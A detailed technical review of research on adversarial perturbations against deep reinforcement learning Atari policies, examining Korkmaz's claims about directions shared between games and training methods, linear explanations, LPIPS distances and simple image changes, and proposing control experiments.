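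*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that policies can easily overfit to clean Atari frames, which lack the noise, occlusion and lighting changes found in photographs. It therefore tests transfer only on policies trained with random noise to make them less sensitive to unfamiliar frames. Perturbations still transferred within a game, and those computed on networks trained to imitate the attacked agent did about as much harm as those computed on a surrogate agent. This suggests that general sensitivity to noise doesn't fully explain transfer within a game. Korkmaz's policies were trained on clean frames, and nobody has published the same test for her transfers between games.

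How well a perturbation transfers can depend on the quantity it targets as well as its shape. In the simulated reaching task of *ARB4WM*, perturbations that targeted an agent's value estimates or the randomness of its choices transferred best to related agents. Those that targeted the consistency of the agent's internal model of the world were more specific to the agent used to create them.

### The game-by-game matrix

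To see which games share directions, Korkmaz computed elastic-net directions in each of the six games and tested them in all six, which gave a matrix of 36 impacts. Each row is the game in which she added the direction, and each column is the game in which she computed it. The six diagonal entries use a direction from another episode of the same game, and the other 30 use a direction from a different game.

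RoadRunner stands out in both its row and its column, because its policy was vulnerable to directions from other games and its own directions did harm in other games. The first result could mean that the RoadRunner policy is fragile under almost any structured change. The second could mean that the perturbation from RoadRunner is unusually disruptive, for example because it contains a conspicuous mark. Neither explanation would show that RoadRunner shares a particular feature with another game. To test that, we would need to compare the impact for a pair of games with the averages for its row and column. If directions from other games had an average impact of 0.8 on the RoadRunner policy, an impact of 0.8 from a JamesBond direction would not be evidence of a feature specific to those two games.

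Korkmaz makes the more general claim that the games contain correlated non-robust features. A direction that harms performance in many games is relevant evidence for that claim even if no pair of games stands out.

She also found that in half of the games, a direction from a different game did at least as much harm as the game's own. In the elastic-net results in the table above, for example, the direction from a different game had an impact of 0.910 in JamesBond, compared with 0.612 for JamesBond's own direction. In CrazyClimber, the impacts were 0.993 and 0.980.

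This finding is less striking than it sounds, because each game's own direction is compared with five foreign ones. If all six were equally harmful on average and differed only by chance, we would expect at least one foreign direction to beat the game's own in five games out of six. A count of three therefore suggests, if anything, that a game's own direction has an advantage, not that foreign directions are generally as harmful. Pong complicates the comparison because its own direction already has the maximum impact of 1.0, so no foreign direction can exceed it.

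Korkmaz tested whether visual similarity between games explains the matrix. She measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares how two images activate a network trained on photographs. In her blog post *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, she reports that the similarity between two games is uncorrelated with the harm that directions do when transferred from one to the other. She gives no correlation coefficient, and six games form only 15 pairs, so the data could not rule out a moderate relationship.

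The result makes it less likely that transfer depends on obvious resemblances, such as similar backgrounds or characters. It has less bearing on fainter ones, because LPIPS aims to match human judgements of similarity and people cannot see non-robust features. The same preprocessing also turns every game into small grey frames, which could create common low-level patterns in games that look quite different to a person.

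Two Atari games differ in their images, rules, rewards and available actions all at once. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*, by Pan, Cao and colleagues, varied some of these separately for two simulated robots. The researchers trained a network against a range of policies to produce a perturbation for each observation, then tested it on policies from conditions it had not encountered. The attack transferred well to policies trained with different physical dynamics, network structures or sets of actions. It was generally weaker against policies trained with a different reward function, which amounts to a different task.

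If the same holds for Atari, transfer between games should be difficult, because each game is a different task. This makes Korkmaz's high elastic-net impacts more surprising and gives a reason to consider causes that do not depend on the task, such as the shared network design and frame format. But Pan and colleagues used a different kind of attack on a different kind of policy, so the comparison is only suggestive.

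### From standard to SA-DDQN policies

For the two settings that change the training algorithm, Korkmaz computed directions on standard policies and added them to the observations of SA-DDQN policies in three games:

| Attacked SA-DDQN policy | Gaussian noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.0 | 0.659 |
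| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

The other game was CrazyClimber for the RoadRunner and Pong policies. She does not name the source for BankHeist.

All six transferred directions did much more harm than noise. A direction from a standard Pong policy reduced the SA-DDQN policy to the minimum score in all ten episodes. In RoadRunner, the direction from CrazyClimber did more harm than the one from RoadRunner, and the gap is more than five times its standard error. But that standard error reflects variation between episodes, and a different randomly chosen RoadRunner frame might have given a more harmful direction.

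These results do not contradict the certificates of Zhang and colleagues, which cover changes of at most 1/255 in each brightness value. A perturbation of fixed l2 norm can easily exceed this limit if it affects few pixels. One spread evenly over 100 pixels exceeds it once its l2 norm is above 0.039. Korkmaz does not report the largest change to a single pixel or say whether she used the elastic-net or the Carlini-Wagner method for these tests.

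Step size matters especially for adversarially trained policies. In Pong, Tekgul and Marchal found that such a policy can withstand one perturbation size and collapse at twice that size. An impact of 1.0 in Pong therefore shows that the direction is harmful at length κ, but not that adversarial training failed to make the policy more tolerant. Korkmaz could have tested this by varying κ and comparing the lengths at which the standard and SA-DDQN policies begin to fail.

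Such a difference in tolerance could also reconcile the 2021 and 2022 results. Suppose adversarial training makes a policy five times less sensitive along some direction. The sensitivity may disappear from a map that records only changes of action. But a step five times as long still has the original effect, so the direction can remain harmful at a larger κ. Adversarial training may also create new sensitivities that directions computed on a standard policy would not reveal.

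Korkmaz goes further and concludes that SA-DDQN and standard policies share "the exact same high-sensitivity directions", but her measurements do not establish this. She never reports the angle between directions from two policies, and the example with κ = 10 showed that a cosine of 0.2, or an angle of about 78 degrees, could be enough to do harm. Two directions with that cosine are far from identical, although their overlap is about 34 times what we would expect by chance in a 28,224-dimensional space.

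She also did not compute directions on the SA-DDQN policies and test them under the same conditions, so we cannot tell whether the transferred directions are among those to which the SA-DDQN policies are most sensitive, or only weakly related to them. It would also be useful to test SA-DDQN directions on standard policies, to see whether the sharing runs both ways.

If Korkmaz's SA-DDQN policies took a single frame, like those of Zhang and colleagues, and her standard policies took the usual stack of four, she must have converted each perturbation from one format to the other. The paper also doesn't describe this conversion, and how she did it could have affected the result.

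Korkmaz tested a narrower range of algorithms than Huang and colleagues, who transferred perturbations between DQN, A3C and TRPO. SA-DDQN is double DQN with an added penalty, so both of her training methods learn Q-values from the same kind of experience. She did not test RADIAL in these experiments.

### Four variants of one Pong policy

Policies may share sensitive directions because they share a network design. To examine this, Korkmaz took directions from a policy trained with prioritised replay and a dueling network, which estimates the value of a state separately from the relative advantage of each action and then combines them. She added the directions to the observations of four policies for Pong:

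| Attacked policy | Gaussian noise | Direction from Pong | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 0.002 | 1.0 | 0.995 |
| With prioritised replay | 0.075 | 1.0 | 0.985 |
| With a dueling network | 0.036 | 1.0 | 0.966 |
| With both | 0.041 | 1.0 | 0.981 |

Every direction from Pong reached the upper limit, and every direction from another game came close. Korkmaz concludes that the sensitive directions do not depend on the network design.

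The test is too easy to support such a broad conclusion. Pong is the game where nearly every direction had an impact close to 1, whichever method produced it. If a direction had ten times the effect needed to change the action, and a different network design cut that to two times, the policy would still lose every point. A game such as TimePilot or BankHeist, where impacts were well below 1, could have shown a partial loss of effect.

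The four policies also include only two network designs, because prioritised replay changes only how training data is chosen. A dueling network normally differs from a plain one only in its last layers and processes the image with the same kind of convolutional layers. If the directions are shared because of those convolutional layers, this test would not reveal that. A more demanding comparison would change how the network processes the frame, for example by using patches of a different size.

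Still, at least three of the four attacked policies in the table must come from different training runs than the source policy. So in Pong, a direction from one run of standard training can ruin policies from other runs, which means its effect does not depend on a quirk of one set of weights.

### Episodes, frames and training runs

Each impact is an average over ten episodes, which is enough to distinguish 0.993 from 0.036 but not to rank similar results. In TimePilot, the elastic-net direction from another game has an impact of 0.312 with a standard error of 0.118, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.58. The policy may have been barely affected, or it may have lost more than half its score.

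The standard errors may also leave out how much the impact varies between directions. Each direction comes from one random frame, and Korkmaz does not say whether all ten episodes used the same direction or each used a new one. If all ten used the same direction, the standard error reflects only variation between episodes. The CrazyClimber impact of 0.993, with a standard error of 0.002, would then precisely measure the impact of one direction, and a direction from another frame might have much less impact. Reporting the impacts of directions from, say, 50 different frames would show whether most frames yield a harmful direction or only a few do.

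The choice of games also limits the findings. The main table covers six of the several dozen Atari games in common use, and the SA-DDQN table covers three of the four games on which Zhang and colleagues had tested their method, omitting Freeway. Six games are enough to show that directions can carry over from one game to another, but too few to estimate how often this happens across Atari, especially when the answer changes with the method.

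The most important missing comparison is a systematic one between training runs of the same algorithm on the same game, which Korkmaz does not report. Huang and colleagues had seen perturbations weaken even when transferred between such runs. When Korkmaz takes a direction from another game, both the game and the trained weights change, so either could cause a fall in impact.

In CrazyClimber, the Carlini-Wagner direction had an impact of 0.956 when it came from the same policy and game, and 0.036 when it came from another game. The two games may not share the relevant feature, or the direction may have depended on something specific to one network's weights, in which case it would also have failed on a second CrazyClimber policy. Adding the direction from one CrazyClimber policy to the observations of another would distinguish between these explanations.

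## What the shared directions say about the features policies use

Korkmaz's main conclusion in 2022 was that Atari games contain non-robust features, that different games contain correlated ones, and that policies learn these features under both standard and adversarial training. The transfer experiments measure scores, so to connect them with features, she recorded which actions changed under a perturbation and what they changed to.

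### The argument in steps

Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. A direction computed on one observation lowers the score when she adds it to every observation of another episode. Random directions of the same length do not.
2. In several games, the direction moves the policy's choice towards one particular action in many different states.
3. Such a consistent move towards an action b is evidence that the direction corresponds to a non-robust feature, which the policy uses to decide when to take b.
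4. Directions from one game also lower scores in other games, so policies for different games have learned correlated non-robust features.
5. Directions from standard policies also harm SA-DDQN policies and policies with a different network design, so the features do not depend on the algorithm or the network.
6. The features therefore belong to the training environments.

Any conclusion about features depends on the third step. A non-robust feature has to be useful, meaning that in clean frames it tends to appear when certain actions or values lead to reward. A consistent move towards b shows that the network's estimate for b rises relative to the others along the direction, but not that clean frames vary along that direction or that the variation predicts reward.

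A perturbation can push a policy consistently towards one action without using any learned feature, as a linear policy shows. Suppose one pixel is black in every training frame. Training changes the weight on a pixel in proportion to the pixel's brightness, so this pixel's weights keep their random starting values. If action b happens to have the largest of these weights, brightening the pixel favours b in every state, although the pixel has never predicted anything. A convolutional network reuses its weights across the screen, so the example does not carry over exactly. But Hussenot and colleagues' masks could push even an untrained network, which has no learned features, towards a chosen action.

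Korkmaz notes that the inference does not work in reverse. A feature may support one action in one state and a different action in another, so a perturbation that reverses the feature need not favour any single action. This is reasonable, but it means that a game without a consistent shift would not be evidence against her account.

### Where the changed actions go

At each step of a perturbed episode, Korkmaz recorded the action the policy took and the action it would have taken on the clean observation. She then calculated the share of steps with differing actions in which the policy took one particular action. In RoadRunner, she counted "left" and "left with fire" as one action because both move the player directly left.

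| Game | Action | Share of changed actions | Even spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrazyClimber | 1 | 0.708 | 0.125 | 5.7 |
| BankHeist | 16 | 0.380 | 0.059 | 6.5 |
| JamesBond | 12 | 0.345 | 0.059 | 5.9 |
| RoadRunner | 4 and 12 | 0.279 | 0.118 | 2.4 |
| TimePilot | 1 | 0.185 | 0.111 | 1.7 |

The last two columns, which are not from her paper, are calculated as if a changed action were equally likely to become any of the game's other actions. There are 17 others in BankHeist, JamesBond and RoadRunner, 8 in CrazyClimber and 9 in TimePilot. She lists the actions only for RoadRunner, and the other counts come from the platform's standard action sets.

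Every share is higher than an even spread would give, but an even spread is a weak baseline. If she picked each action because it had received many of the changes, its share would be above average even if the changes were random. Policies also take some actions much more often than others. Suppose a policy takes one action 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly among 17 others. If a perturbation replaced each choice with a random draw from this mix, the most common action would account for 29% of the changed actions. The RoadRunner share is slightly below 29%, and the JamesBond share is not far above it. A better baseline would be the share that the same action receives when something else disrupts the policy, such as noise strong enough to change many actions.

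The percentages also do not show how many actions changed in total. If the perturbation changed 10% of actions in CrazyClimber, a share of 0.708 would amount to about 7% of all steps. She does not say whether the percentages come from directions computed in the same game or in another one. The table omits Pong, where the impacts were highest.

CrazyClimber has the largest share, but it may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the third step of the argument depends on a shift across many different states. Korkmaz reports that the perturbed agent got stuck in one state, where almost any other action would probably have freed it. While the agent is stuck, the policy receives nearly the same frame and makes nearly the same mistake at every step. If the agent spent 700 of 1,000 steps there, that one situation could account for 700 of the recorded changes.

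JamesBond is a better case. In the heat maps for this game, the perturbation replaces many different clean actions with the same few actions. The mix of actions the policy would have taken on clean frames also stayed close to the mix in an unperturbed episode, so the policy was probably still encountering a normal range of situations. The same holds for RoadRunner and TimePilot. In BankHeist, CrazyClimber and Pong, the mix changed a lot, which suggests that the perturbation led the game into unusual situations.

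### Why a fixed direction did more harm in JamesBond

The shift towards action 12 also explains why a fixed elastic-net direction did more harm in JamesBond than a different direction for each state (0.612 against 0.098). The player must jump over obstacles to stay alive, and Korkmaz reports that a player who keeps taking action 12 does not jump far enough. The state-specific directions led to different actions in different states.

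Switching to a close second choice often makes little difference. In a game with 18 actions, each movement is available with and without the fire button, so switching between the two leaves the movement unchanged. The new perturbations may therefore have changed many actions without much effect on the character's path.

Mistakes in different directions also partly cancel. If 100 mistakes each push a character one pixel left or right at random, the character typically ends up about 10 pixels from where it should be, compared with 100 pixels if they all push it left.

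The impact of a fixed direction therefore depends partly on how much repeating an action lowers the score in a given game. A direction that makes the policy repeat a harmless action would have a low impact, even if it changed as many actions as a high-impact direction.

### The linear case

Korkmaz's linear proposition gives conditions under which one direction must work in many states. Each action a has a weight vector w(a), and the policy takes the action with the highest score w(a) · x on the observation x. The proposition covers a set of states that supply much of the reward, and it makes these assumptions:

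- The weight vectors are not too alike: w(a) · w(a′) is less than α times the squared length of the shorter vector, for some α below 1.
- No weight vector is more than β times as long as another.
- In each of these states, the best action's score is ahead of every other score by more than c and less than d.
- Some action b earns nothing in many of these states.

The proof compares a step along w(b) with a random step of the same length:

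1. Before the step, no action is ahead of b by d or more.
2. Adding ε · w(b) to x raises the score of b by ε‖w(b)‖². It raises the score of any other action by less than α times that amount.
3. Every other action therefore loses more than ε(1 − α)‖w(b)‖² relative to b.
4. If ε = 2d / ((1 − α)‖w(b)‖²), this loss is more than 2d. An action that was ahead by less than d is now behind by more than d, so the policy takes b in every one of these states.
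5. A random vector in n dimensions is nearly at right angles to any fixed vector. Its effect on the scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so for large n it is almost certainly too small to overcome the lead c.

Now suppose the weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and that the best action scores 1 higher than the others. The formula gives a step of length 2, which raises the score of b by 2 and leaves the other scores unchanged, so b goes from 1 behind to 1 ahead. In 28,224 dimensions, a random step of length 2 typically changes each score by 2/168, or 0.012, and the difference between two scores by about 0.017. Overturning a lead of 1 would take a change about 60 times that typical difference. If the successful step were spread evenly over the observation, it would change each brightness value by about three grey levels, so it need not be conspicuous.

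The direction in the proposition differs slightly from the one that Korkmaz's experiments would find in a linear policy. If the policy takes a and b is the runner-up, the shortest step that changes the action to b is along w(b) − w(a), which lowers the score of a and raises the score of b. In the example above, a step of length 0.8 in this direction reduces the lead of a over b by 1.13, enough to change the action. It reduces the lead of any third action over b by only 0.57, so in states where the policy prefers a third action, its action does not change. Once the step is longer than 1.41, the policy chooses b in those states too.

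Her heat maps show both patterns. In BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, the main shift is from one particular action to another, while in JamesBond many actions change to the same one. She interprets both patterns as signs of features, but in the linear example the difference between them comes entirely from the length of the step. Repeating the measurement at several values of κ would show whether the same is true of deep networks.

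The proposition explains why directions are shared between the states of one policy, but not between games, because w(b) belongs to one policy and the proof does not relate it to the weight vectors of another. A step of length 2 along the direction would overturn a lead of 1 in a second linear policy only if the direction's cosine with one of that policy's weight vectors exceeded its cosine with the preferred action's vector by more than 0.5. If the two policies are unrelated, a direction from the first acts as a random direction in the second, and the typical difference is 0.008.

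The proof also doesn't require the weights to encode anything useful. Random weight vectors of similar length in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so a long enough step along w(b) would also make an untrained linear policy take b in every state. The untrained policy would lose little reward because it earns little to begin with, but its actions would shift as consistently as a trained policy's.

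### Are the networks roughly linear?

In 2024, Korkmaz wrote that the shared directions revealed an "approximately linear structure" in deep policies. In *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), she also described them as demonstrating "hidden linearity". If Q-values behave like weighted sums, a perturbation would change them by about the same amount in every state, which would explain why one direction works on so many frames.

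Linearity is compatible with non-robust features, since a weight vector can respond to a useful but fragile pattern. But if linearity alone explains why states share adversarial directions, the sharing is not separate evidence that policies use non-robust features.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023) complicate the linear reading in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*. They measured how the loss J, which is low when the policy is confident of its action, changes when they add a small random step to an observation. If J were linear over that distance, the average change would be zero for both clean and perturbed observations. The two averages clearly differed, and they concluded that the linear approximation is inaccurate.

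This does not settle whether the Q-values are linear, because J includes a softmax and would be curved even if they were. The sign of the curvature is more informative, because J can only curve upwards if the Q-values are exact weighted sums. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's best detector relies on J curving downwards, more strongly around clean observations than around perturbed ones. They report that it works against six perturbation methods, which is indirect evidence that the Q-values are not linear at very small distances. The network could still be roughly linear over the longer steps in the transfer experiments.

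Neither possibility explains the transfer between games. Even if all the networks were linear, their weight vectors would still have to overlap, and linearity wouldn't explain why training on different games makes them overlap.

### Network design and frame format

The policies may share these directions because they were more alike than their games. They used similar convolutional layers and received small grey frames prepared in the same way. Such layers may respond strongly to certain patterns regardless of what they have learned. For example, the first layer of the standard network starts a new patch every four pixels, so a pattern that repeats every four pixels gives every patch the same input.

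This possibility weakens the inference that shared directions come from the environments. When a direction works in six games with different rules, images and rewards, it makes sense to look for the cause in what stayed the same. The games may well share faint patterns that predict reward, for instance in how moving objects look after the images are shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. But the network, preprocessing and learning method also stayed nearly the same, and Korkmaz's test of four DQN variants in Pong varied these very little.

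Evidence from a very different policy suggests that these factors matter for at least one kind of sharing. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and carries information from frame to frame. Its input was colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. In Pong, a universal perturbation of Tekgul and Marchal's kind, with changes of up to 24/255 (about 0.094) per value, reduced its score only from 21 to 18. Such perturbations at about a tenth of that size had brought a DQN policy close to the minimum score in the same game. The harm from a fixed direction therefore depends heavily on the policy. The comparison does not show which difference between the policies was responsible, or test whether a direction from one would harm the other.

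Other results suggest that what a network has learned also matters. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* attacked DQN and PPO agents in four Atari games using perturbations computed on three kinds of substitute network:

- An imitator learns to predict the agent's action.
- An assessor learns to predict the agent's future reward.
- A "psychic" learns to predict the next frame and never sees the agent's actions or rewards.

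The imitator and the assessor had the same design apart from the output layer, and both learned from the agent's play. The imitator's perturbations were still more effective, and the assessor's generally had to be larger to do the same harm. This suggests that design and frame format don't fully explain transfer. The study's explanation is that networks trained on related tasks use input features in similar ways. However, noisy rewards made the assessor's task harder to learn, which could have made its gradients less reliable.

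The psychic usually produced the weakest perturbations, but in Breakout they were about as strong as the others. It was trained without the agent's actions, but its predictions still reflected the agent's behaviour because it learned from frames of the agent playing. In Pong, its perturbations were noticeable around the ball and paddles, which are visible objects that any good policy must track. This kind of transfer therefore need not involve patterns that people cannot see.

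Changing the reward function weakened Pan and colleagues' attack on simulated robots more than changing the network did. This also suggests that network design can't be the whole explanation for the shared directions, and that the learned task matters too.

### Harm from repeating an action

Part of the apparent sharing may come from how the experiments measure it. In many games, a policy that repeats almost any single action will score badly. A direction from another game can therefore lower the score just by pushing the policy far enough towards any one of the harmful actions, without reversing any particular feature. A conspicuous mark on the screen might do that as well as a faint pattern.

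Although this does not explain why a direction changes the policy's action, it does explain how weak or accidental overlaps between policies could produce impacts near 1. In Pong, for instance, one direction might make every policy move its paddle to the top of the screen, while another makes every policy stand still. The policies would lose nearly every point in both cases, so the impact alone would not show which behavior a direction caused.

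Which actions an attack changes can matter more to the total reward than how much it changes them. Wang and colleagues attacked a simulated walking robot with two versions of their method, one aimed at the policy's estimate of long-term reward and the other at its prediction of immediate reward. Both changed the probabilities of the robot's actions by similar amounts (1.130 and 1.054 on their measure), but the first cut the total reward by 26.07% and the second by only 4.84%.

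A researcher could measure the effect of repetition directly by leaving the observations clean and forcing the policy to take action b in the same share of frames as under the perturbation. If the score fell just as far, the impact would mainly reflect how much taking b that often lowers the score. The share of changed actions, reported separately for each game, would then be a better measure than the score of how far the directions are shared.

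### Why Gaussian noise is a weak control

Gaussian noise can be harmless to a policy with many weaknesses, because it spreads its energy over all 28,224 dimensions and puts almost none of it in any particular direction. If a policy were fragile along 100 orthogonal directions, the component of the noise in the space they span would have about 6% of the noise's total length. With 1,000 such directions, it would have 19%.

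A direction that does more harm than noise is not a typical random direction, but this does not show that the source policy's learning had anything to do with the harm. A stripe, a bright spot or a small shift of the image might do as much damage. Korkmaz herself argued in 2023 that sensitive directions are abundant, because changes chosen without reference to any policy could also ruin scores.

Wang and colleagues used a stricter comparison. They computed 600 perturbations for the walking robot, found the 32 directions that captured most of their variation, and searched in every frame for the most harmful combination of those directions. For the control, they ran the same search with 32 random directions. The original attack reduced reward by 26.07%, and the control reduced it by 6.90%. Both attacks combined the same number of directions and could adapt to each frame, so neither factor can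 explain the difference.

But random directions are again a weak control. The images had 12,288 values, so 32 random directions capture only about 5% of the length of a typical gradient. The version aimed at immediate reward is a stronger control, because its 32 directions come from the same network and the same task. It did even less harm than the random version. But it also searched for a different goal in every frame, so the choice of directions may not be the only reason it did less harm.

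### Controls that would separate the explanations

Nobody appears to have published such controls for Korkmaz's transfers between games. The table lists four possible tests, all using perturbations with the same l2 norm as the original direction. The predictions are inferences from each explanation, not results.

| Test | If policies share useful fragile features | If design and frame format cause the sharing | If any strong mark does harm |
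|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the perturbation's entries | Little harm | Little harm | About as much harm |
| Use a random pattern with the same mix of spatial frequencies | Little harm | Possibly as much harm | Less harm, if it changes each pixel less |
| Compute the direction on an untrained network | Little harm | About as much harm | About as much harm, if equally concentrated |
| Compute the direction on a trained policy with a different first layer | About as much harm | Less harm | About as much harm, if equally concentrated |

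An untrained network's perturbations may be spread over more pixels than a trained network's. To remove this difference, a researcher could sort the entries of both perturbations by size, then replace the untrained network's largest entry with the trained network's largest, its second largest with the trained network's second largest, and so on. The result would keep the untrained network's pattern but have the same l1, l2 and l-infinity norms as the trained network's perturbation.

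A further test would be to train the network on recorded games with the rewards shuffled between frames, so that nothing in the frames predicts the rewards. If directions from this network did as much harm in other games as those from a normal policy, the transfer could not depend on features that are useful for play.

The explanations can also be true together. A direction could start from a useful feature, transfer to other policies because their networks are similar, and do most of its damage by making them repeat one action. Measuring how much harm remains under each control would therefore be more informative than trying to choose one explanation. Even if a direction passed every test, researchers would still need an equivalent of the relabelling experiment to show that it carries information useful for play.

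### What other groups have tested

No one appears to have independently replicated Korkmaz's transfers between Atari games or published a critique of her inference about features. Her later papers add no new measurements of these transfers. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a short 2024 paper, reprints the 2022 results for SA-DDQN policies with the same averages and standard errors, and refers readers to the original for details. Korkmaz's blog post summarises the 2022 experiments.

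Huang and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, and *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* have tested parts of the claim. Together, their experiments establish that policies for the same or closely related tasks share adversarial directions. None of them tests whether a direction from one Atari game harms a policy for another, or whether a shared direction corresponds to a useful feature. Tekgul and Asokan's fingerprints show that some directions are specific to one training run, so the features that Korkmaz attributes to the environments could account for only some of a policy's sensitive directions.

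## 2023: sensitive directions found without access to the policy

The directions that Korkmaz transferred between games in 2022 all came from a search against a trained policy. In 2023, she tested changes that require no access to a policy, such as brightening the screen or rotating it by a degree or two. These harmed standard policies about as much as Carlini-Wagner perturbations did. She concluded that sensitive directions are abundant, and that adversarially trained policies are less robust to such changes than standard ones.

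### Six simple changes to the screen

Korkmaz chose six kinds of change and applied one of them to every observation in an episode. The settings varied between the five games she tested.

| Change | What it does to the frame |
|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | Replaces each pixel value s with αs + β |
| Blur | Replaces each pixel with the median of the 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 block around it |
| Rotation | Turns the frame about its centre by 1.4 to 5 degrees |
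| Shift | Moves the frame by at most two pixels horizontally and two vertically |
| Perspective | Distorts the frame so that its corners move by at most one to three pixels |
| Compression | Discards fine detail and leaves blocky artefacts, as saving a JPEG file can |

Her β values range from −275 to 40, which implies a brightness scale of 0 to 255. In JamesBond she used α = 0.9 and β = 20, which makes black pixels 20 grey levels brighter and leaves pixels of value 200 unchanged. In Riverraid, a shooting game, she used α = 2.4 and β = −275. If the program clips values outside this scale, these settings turn every pixel below about 115 black and every pixel above about 220 white.

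She calls the changes policy-independent because the formulas use no information about the policy. But an attacker who doesn't know which strength of change works in a given game might have to try several and watch the score.

### Measuring how different two frames look

Pixel norms are a poor guide to how visible these changes are. Shifting a frame by one pixel can turn pixels along an edge from black to white, although a person would hardly notice. Korkmaz therefore used LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), the measure with which she had compared games in 2022. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. LPIPS compares two images in four steps:

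1. Pass both images through a network trained on photographs and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the vector of activations to length 1.
3. Multiply each entry by a fixed weight and take the squared distance between the two images' vectors.
4. Average these distances over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

To set the weights, the researchers showed people a small patch of a photograph with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Even without the weights, three standard networks matched people's choices 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the l2 norm. This is a real improvement, but people judged photographs, not grey game frames.

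Two of the steps could make LPIPS misleading for games. Step 2 discards the overall strength of the network's activations, so a contrast change that strengthens all the activations at a position by the same factor adds nothing to the distance. Step 4 averages over the whole frame, so a change to a tiny object adds little, even if the game depends on that object. A 3 by 3 median blur erases any isolated bright spot of fewer than five pixels, which might include the ball in Pong. Blurring in Pong had an LPIPS distance of only 0.035, but the standard policy lost every point.

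### The comparison with Carlini-Wagner perturbations

For each game, Korkmaz compared the harm done by each change with its average LPIPS distance from the clean frames. The results for brightness and contrast were:

| Game | Impact, Carlini-Wagner | Distance, Carlini-Wagner | Impact, brightness and contrast | Distance, brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.982 | 0.066 | 0.966 | 0.031 |
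| JamesBond | 0.451 | 0.262 | 0.913 | 0.011 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 0.613 | 1.0 | 0.219 |
| Riverraid | 0.928 | 0.271 | 0.951 | 0.215 |
| TimePilot | 0.567 | 0.134 | 0.663 | 0.105 |

The gap is by far the largest in JamesBond, where the brightness change did twice as much harm as Carlini-Wagner at less than a twentieth of the distance, although the Carlini-Wagner impact has a standard error of 0.231. Across all six changes and five games, 22 of the 30 results had at least as much impact as Carlini-Wagner at a smaller distance. Most of the differences in impact are too small to rank the methods, so the main finding is that simple changes do comparable harm.

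The claim that the simple changes also look more similar to the clean frames depends on which adversarial perturbations they are compared with. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an LPIPS distance in Freeway of about 0.002 for perturbations of at most 1/255 per pixel, compared with 0.035 for a one-degree rotation and 0.046 for a change of brightness and contrast. Korkmaz's 30 distances for simple changes are all at least 0.011. Perturbations of 1/255 ruined standard policies in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, so an adversarial perturbation can probably do the same harm at a much smaller perceptual distance than any of the simple changes.

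Korkmaz's Carlini-Wagner perturbations may have been unusually large, or LPIPS may have overstated how visible they were. LPIPS relies on a neural network, which is itself vulnerable to adversarial inputs. *R-LPIPS* (2023) gives examples in which changes of at most 0.05 per pixel produce a large LPIPS distance, while *E-LPIPS* (2019) gives examples of image pairs that look very different to people but are close under LPIPS. Both papers found their examples by deliberately searching for LPIPS errors, so the examples show only that such errors are possible here.

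### Is a rotation a direction?

In the 2022 experiments, a direction was one fixed vector that Korkmaz added to every observation. The 2023 paper defines a "high-sensitivity direction function", which can assign a different change to each observation. The function must keep every changed observation within a chosen LPIPS distance of the original and reduce the expected reward below a chosen fraction of its clean value. A policy-independent function must do this for every policy in some set without using information about any of them.

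Of the six changes, only a pure brightness shift (α = 1) is a fixed vector, and therefore a universal perturbation. It adds β to every pixel of every frame, except where the program clips values at the ends of the scale. If α is not 1, the change to a pixel is (α − 1)s + β, which depends on the frame.

A rotation also changes each frame by a different vector. If R is the matrix that rotates a frame s, a linear policy gives an action with weight vector w the score w · (Rs) on the rotated frame, which equals (Rᵀw) · s. Since Rᵀ rotates by the same angle in the opposite direction, rotating the screen has the same effect as rotating all the policy's weights the other way. The weights no longer line up with the objects they respond to. The policy can fail for this reason even if it relies only on large, visible objects, so the failure is not evidence of non-robust features or of a shared direction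 in the 2022 sense.

Korkmaz argues that harmful directions must be common because she can find them without a search. Her results show that many different kinds of change are harmful. But Gaussian noise did little harm in her 2022 experiments, so harmful directions may be numerous and still make up only a tiny share of all possible directions.

The 2023 definition also no longer requires a random step of the same length to be harmless. This matters because the simple changes can be long. Adding 20 grey levels to every value has an l2 norm of about 13, and Gaussian noise of that length would typically change each value by 0.078. Kos and Song's Pong policy had already broken down under noise of between 0 and 0.05 per pixel. A policy that fails under a large brightness change might therefore fail under almost any change of that length, and only a test with random noise of the same length could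 rule this out.

### SA-DDQN and RADIAL under the same changes

Korkmaz then tested adversarially trained policies in two games, using the same settings as for the standard policies. The impacts were:

| Change | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | BankHeist, standard | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL | Pong, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
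| Compression | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.984 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.989 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

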